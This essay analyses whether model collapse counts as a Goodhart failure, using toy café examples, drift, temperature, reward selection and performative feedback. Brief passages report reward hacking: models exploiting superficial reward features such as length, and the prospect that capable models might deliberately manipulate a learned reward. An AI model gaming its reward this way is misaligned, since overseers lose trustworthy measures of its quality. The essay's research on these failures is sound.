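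Suppose two developers start with different human text but use the same kind of model, and each trains only on its own latest output. Iterated learning predicts that their models will become alike, because both move towards the same prior. Performative prediction with perfect fitting gives no reason to expect this, because every distribution is stable and the two models can stay different indefinitely.

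The experiment by Guo, Wu and Yiu slightly favours iterated learning here. The chains that began with natural and artificial text differed in compositionality score by 0.07 at generation 3 but by only 0.02 at generation 10. Very different texts can have the same score, though, so a better test would compare the texts directly.

If the developers instead start with the same text but use different kinds of model, iterated learning predicts that the models will diverge, each moving towards its own prior. The performative prediction framework doesn't predict whether this will happen unless we specify how each model distorts its data.

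Performative prediction is more useful once real data enter the loop, because it shows how large a share of them is needed and how quickly old errors fade. The basic theorem of iterated learning leaves such data out, but the two-language example can include them if half of the learners, chosen at random, hear a real speaker of language 2. Among learners who sample, the long-run share of language 1 then falls from 60% to 45%. Language 1 persists because a single word is weak evidence against the prior. Even if every learner heard a real speaker of language 2, 36% would still adopt language 1.

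## Is model collapse a Goodhart failure?

Some forms of model collapse are Goodhart failures, but the basic loss of rare cases through resampling is better understood as a separate statistical process. Goodhart's law describes what happens when people optimize a measure in place of the goal it stands for. Low-temperature sampling and reward-based selection both favor outputs that score well on a measure, and favoring them more strongly does more damage. Resampling loses rare cases even when no measure is being optimized. Nobody appears to have published a test of model collapse against the standard types of Goodhart failure, so the comparison has to start from the definitions.

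### Goodhart's law and its four types

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. For example, a hospital told to cut its average waiting time might treat the easiest patients first.

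*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four types, which Garrabrant had introduced with basketball examples in the 2017 forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In most of the examples, the proxy is height and the goal is skill at basketball.

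- Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Tall people tend to be better players, but a random seven-foot person is probably worse than the best player, who may be much shorter.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to extreme cases in which the usual relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk.
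- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on one variable and the other doesn't follow, or when the intervention itself changes how they are related. Practising basketball won't make anyone taller.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy. Aspiring players might lie about their height.

Another forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't a Goodhart failure, because height was an imperfect measure of skill before anyone selected for it and selection needn't make it worse.

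### The case for calling it Goodhart

A developer wants a model that fits the world's data, but training can only measure the model's fit to a dataset, which is used as a proxy. Training optimizes this proxy very hard, and the proxy works well as long as the dataset is a sample of what people write.

Once earlier models have written part of the dataset, a new model can improve its score by copying patterns in their output. In Guo and colleagues' story experiment, perplexity on the training text kept improving while the stories became less varied. Wyllie and colleagues' classifiers agreed almost perfectly with their predecessors' labels even as they got worse at the original task. In both cases, the models did well on the measure but worse on the actual goal, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

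This can happen even if nobody cheats or chooses a bad measure. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that a language model's training data are ordinarily causally independent of its actions, but that this assumption fails when models train on AI-generated text. The output of optimized models has then broken the link that made the proxy useful.

*Strong Model Collapse* describes model collapse as gradual overfitting to patterns in synthetic data, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* classes many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart. If both are right, much of model collapse is also extremal Goodhart. But "overfitting" is a loose term here, because a model may learn a generator's consistent mistakes without fitting its data too closely, and a larger sample from the same generator won't correct them.

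### How well does each type fit?

Regressional Goodhart describes a single round quite well. In the café's first round, the sample happened to contain too many coffees and too few of the other drinks, and the next model copied those frequencies. This new model gives the sample about 3.4 times the probability given by the model that produced it, so it scores higher on the proxy by fitting noise.

In the usual case, the only harm is a choice that turns out less good than it looked. In the loop, the noise that one model fits becomes part of the next model's training target, and the definition doesn't cover this build-up. The standard remedy doesn't address it either. Garrabrant recommends checking the result against a second proxy with independent errors, such as test data set aside in advance. If the developer sets aside synthetic orders from the latest batch, testing on them can show how far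 the new model differs from its predecessor, but the orders contain all the errors that the predecessor had inherited, so the test can't detect those.

Extremal Goodhart applies to samplers that favor likely output. The most probable sequence of 1,000 orders from the café's model is 1,000 coffees, because coffee is always the likeliest drink, but a real batch of orders is almost never all coffee. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, draws the same contrast between typical outputs, which avoid extremal Goodhart, and the results of optimizing too hard. Unbiased resampling may also end with only coffee, but through random drift.

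Manheim and Garrabrant include changes of regime under the extremal type. Their example is a gauge that becomes unreliable at extreme readings, because it reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. Human and synthetic data could be treated as two regimes, since fit to the dataset means something different in each, but moving from one to the other doesn't require an unusually good fit. A dataset becomes synthetic when a model writes it, even if every model so far has fitted its data poorly.

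Adversarial Goodhart fits worst, because a closed loop contains no agent with a rival goal. Even a table of three drink frequencies can collapse, and it can't game anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes a similar comparison between the four types and another training process, in which a language model optimizes a learned reward. According to the paper, adversarial effects were unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, but more capable models might do so.

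Causal Goodhart is the closest match to model collapse. In Manheim and Garrabrant's main example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building many windmills in one area changes the wind there, so the model stops being accurate even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly. A developer who learns the statistics of web text and then releases a program that writes more of it is in much the same position.

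Garrabrant thought that machine learning mostly avoided this problem. Choosing the algorithm that scores best on some test inputs doesn't change how well it performs, so the choice can't make the test less reliable. But when models train on earlier models' output, the choice affects later models, because the chosen model generates some of their training data and perhaps some of their test data.

Manheim and Garrabrant also divide causal Goodhart into three cases, one of which matches a training loop quite closely. In that case, someone intervenes on a variable that lies between the goal and the measure. In training, what people write determines the dataset's contents, which determine the training score. Filling the dataset with model output interrupts this chain, so the score can improve without the model describing human writing any better.

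Causal Goodhart still leaves out much of what makes model collapse distinctive. In the simple version of the intermediary case, the intervention immediately makes the goal and the measure independent. But the second model's data in the training loop still carry most of the information in the first dataset, and the connection weakens over many generations. Causal Goodhart also doesn't predict that rare cases will disappear first, or that sample size determines how fast collapse happens.

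The motive also differs. In the formal definition, someone intervenes to maximize the measure, whereas developers release models for other reasons and change the web's text as a side effect. The windmill example fits model collapse better than the definition does, because windmills also slow the wind as a side effect.

### The case against

Hot chocolate can disappear from the café's orders even without a model. Suppose someone writes each of 1,000 orders on a slip of paper and puts the slips in a box. They draw a slip at random, copy it, put it back, and repeat this until they have 1,000 copies, which go into the next box. Hot chocolate is as likely to disappear this way as in the loop of models that copy frequencies exactly, even though nobody fits, scores or chooses anything.

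If Goodhart's law is about optimization, it can't explain a loss that happens without optimization. One would also expect a misleading measure to shift the slips in a particular direction, but hot chocolate's share stays the same on average. The loss also slows when the box is larger, which a bad measure wouldn't explain, since a larger sample doesn't correct it.

Published accounts often describe model collapse in statistical terms. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* treats recursive training as a random walk of the model's parameters, which biased estimation speeds up. In Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo calls model collapse basically a statistical problem, because word frequencies in machine-generated text no longer match those in text written by people. He wasn't discussing Goodhart's law, and his explanation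 is compatible with causal Goodhart, so his comment isn't an objection to classifying model collapse as a Goodhart failure.

A defender of the Goodhart view can correctly reply that real models optimize, and that even the café's copying model, despite its simple arithmetic, has the best possible fit to its data. We can therefore use Goodhart's terms to describe what the copying model loses. But the box of slips loses the same things at the same rate, so this description doesn't help us predict anything we could not already predict from drift.

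### Does more optimization make it worse?

One way to tell the processes apart is to optimize the proxy harder, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the goal is met less well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy too hard is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount.

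Suppose that the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and that the goal and the noise both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and the same variance. The expected goal value is then half the proxy value. Options with a proxy value of 4 have an expected goal value of 2, and those with 6 have an expected goal value of 3, so stronger selection still improves the expected result. But if the noise is occasionally enormous, it accounts for most of the very highest proxy values, and extreme selection may do no better than choosing at random.

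*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which applies Goodhart's law to trained models, uses "benign" for cases where optimization remains useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the classification to cases where the goal and the error aren't independent. A test for harm from further optimization will therefore exclude much of regressional Goodhart, roughly as *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* recommends.

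Pure resampling gives an awkward result if the proxy is fit to the latest dataset. Suppose each model starts from its predecessor and moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new frequencies. With $M$ samples per generation, the expected diversity score follows

$$\mathbb{E}[H_{n+1}] = \left(1-\frac{\eta^2}{M}\right)\mathbb{E}[H_n].$$

With 1,000 orders and a full fit ($\eta = 1$), the café loses about 10% of its diversity in 100 generations. With a half step each generation ($\eta = 0.5$), it loses about 2.5%, and a drink missing from one sample keeps half its probability instead of dropping to zero. Weaker optimization does less damage, which supports the Goodhart view.

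However, the result depends on where training starts. Suppose that every model starts with equal probabilities for the three drinks, and that incomplete training leaves 1% of this starting point in the final model. Hot chocolate's expected share then rises from 1% to about 4% in ten generations. Less optimization has replaced a random error with a systematic one. A full fit also does almost no harm when the sample is large. With a million orders per generation, the café loses about 0.01% of its diversity in 100 generations.

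Low-temperature sampling is a much clearer case of Goodhart failure. The proxy is the model's own probability, which developers use as a rough guide to quality. However large the samples are, a bell curve loses 99% of its variance in 459 generations at a temperature of 0.99, in 44 at 0.9 and in 7 at 0.5. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the lower temperature also did far more damage, at least when new synthetic data replaced the old data.

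Whether this counts as a Goodhart failure depends on what the developer wanted. Individual outputs may well improve, as the pictures did in Alemohammad and colleagues' biased loops. But if the developer wanted a model that represents the full range of human data, the model's own probabilities were a poor guide from the start, and relying on them more heavily moves it further from that goal.

Output selected by reward also shifts more when the selection is stronger. In the café where customers choose their favourites, ten rounds of selection raise hot chocolate's share from 1% to 32%. If their preferences are twice as strong, so that each drink's weight is squared, ten rounds raise it to about 90%. This is a success if the café wants to serve what people like, because popularity is then the goal itself, but a failure if it wants an accurate record of what people order.

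Problems are more likely when a reward stands in for something harder to measure. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high reward correlates with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. OpenAI's goblins fit this pattern, because the company wanted playfulness and its reward also favoured creatures.

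Repeating the whole loop provides a second check. If 100 cafés start with the same record and resample it without bias, about 62 will end up with only coffee, 37 with only tea and one with only hot chocolate. They will all end up with coffee if the temperature is low and the samples are large, or with hot chocolate if customers choose their favourites.

| Loop | Effect of more pressure on the proxy | Effect of larger samples | Repeated runs |
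|---|---|---|---|
| Pure resampling | Depends on where training starts | Slow the loss | End in different places |
| Low temperature | Faster loss of variety | Don't remove the bias | End in the same place |
| Reward-selected output | Faster shift to high-reward output | Don't remove the bias | End in the same place |

Agreement between runs does not prove a Goodhart failure. The cross-hatching on the generated faces in Alemohammad and colleagues' study probably came from the network's design, and such a flaw would recur in every run even though nobody rewarded it. Only the pressure test can distinguish this kind of flaw from a bad proxy, and it requires a setting that the researcher can turn up or down.

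### Is there a missing category?

Manheim and Garrabrant write of "(at least) four" mechanisms, so there may be others. An obvious candidate is performative feedback, in which a proxy would fail because deploying a model changes the data on which later models are trained or judged. No one seems to have proposed it by name as a fifth type, but some published work comes close to doing so.

In the LessWrong post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness*, Mateusz classifies failures by what someone gets wrong about a system and why. One of the reasons is a "non-interference failure", in which a person correctly learns a relationship that would have continued to hold, but their own intervention breaks it. A developer whose models flood the web with text is a natural example, since the developer's knowledge of how web text relates to human writing was accurate until the models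 changed that relationship.

The post doesn't discuss model collapse, and two of its assumptions make it uncertain whether its account applies. For simplicity, it treats learning and intervention as separate stages, whereas the training loop alternates between them. It also counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the result falls short of expectations and the person then sees that they should have acted differently. A developer who had to delete the original data for legal reasons might retrain on synthetic data, knowing that drift would eliminate the rare cases. If that happened as expected, it would not be a Goodhart failure by this definition.

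*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) argues that performative prediction is more than a new name for Goodhart's law, because the environment can change without deliberate manipulation. For example, drivers who follow a navigation system's advice can congest the recommended route without trying to game the system. This distinguishes performative prediction from adversarial Goodhart but not from causal Goodhart, which doesn't require deliberate manipulation either, as in the windmill example.

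Even if the category existed, model collapse might not belong in it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines performativity as a causal influence of predictions on what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) traces that influence to the effect of predictions on people, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also associates performative predictions with cases that concern people. Neither a box of slips nor a laboratory experiment whose output nobody reads changes what anyone drinks. Bertrand and colleagues see connections between their stability theorems and performative prediction, but note that performative prediction concerns supervised learning, in which a model predicts a known kind of answer.

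Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes the broader view and treats training on generated text as one case of performative feedback. In his basic model, the outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, $f^*$, with strength $\alpha$, and a part that follows the current prediction, $f_t$, with strength $\beta$. Retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions then gives

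$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Estimating a mean from mixed data fits this equation if $\alpha$ is the share of fresh human data, $\beta$ is the synthetic share, and there is no penalty. When synthetic data replaces all the human data, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1, so $f_{t+1} = f_t$ and nothing is lost. This is correct for unlimited data, which the equation assumes, but the equation leaves out the sampling noise that makes rare cases disappear. A performative category could therefore include the loop without explaining why the tail of the distribution disappears first.

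Loops in which people respond to the model are stronger candidates for Goodhart failures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, for example, users' tastes change along with the model. Ordinary web contamination is an intermediate case, because deployment changes the data that developers collect but may not change what people write.

### What turns on the label

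The classification matters mainly because each one points to a different remedy.

| Classification | Remedy it suggests | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional Goodhart | Test on independent human data | Finds the damage but doesn't repair it |
| Extremal Goodhart | Optimize less, with a higher temperature or a weaker reward | Drift |
| Causal Goodhart | Keep model output out of the training data | Errors and gaps in the human data |
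| Adversarial Goodhart | Use checks that are secret or hard to game | Losses that no one intended |
| Drift | Draw larger samples and keep old data | Biases that recur in every generation |
| Performative feedback | Maintain a source of data that models don't influence | Noise, if that source is small |

A wrong diagnosis can lead a developer to fix only part of the problem. Suppose the café's developer treats collapse purely as a Goodhart problem. They stop all selection and sample at a temperature of 1, but still replace the data with 1,000 new orders each generation. Hot chocolate will still probably vanish within 100 generations. Another developer treats collapse purely as drift and increases the sample to a million orders, but leaves the temperature at 0.9. After ten generations, only about six of the million orders are for hot chocolate, and these soon disappear.

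Regularization can suit one kind of loop better than another. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends it against extremal Goodhart, and Hardt proves that it can control strong feedback. Suppose a video platform promotes whatever it expects people to watch, so that each predicted minute adds three minutes of actual viewing ($\beta = 3$) to what the video's quality would attract on its own ($\alpha = 1$). Without a regularization penalty, predictions that start at zero rise to 1, 4 and then 13 times the quality signal, and keep growing. With a penalty of $\delta = 6$, they settle at a quarter of the quality signal.

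The platform now has its videos in the right order, but every figure is too low. That may be good enough for a ranking. A language model also needs the right probabilities, and dividing all the scores behind them by 4 would have the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 4.

Hardt's model also suggests a way to measure the feedback. If the mixture of data stays constant, each change from one model to the next is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous change, so three successive models are enough to calculate $\beta$. With 10% fresh data and no penalty, each change would be 90% as large as the one before. A developer could in principle estimate the synthetic share this way without a detector. Sampling noise would make the estimate less precise, and Hardt points out that the calculation fails if the environment changes for other reasons.

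The causal reading supports filtering data by origin, which *Context Collapse* lists among the proposed remedies. But a "written by a person" label is itself a proxy, and it becomes a target as soon as developers pay for it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward. If human text sells for more, some sellers will generate text with a model and certify it as their own. Garrabrant suggests keeping a proxy secret from ordinary adversaries, which here would mean not letting sellers run the detector on their text before submitting it.
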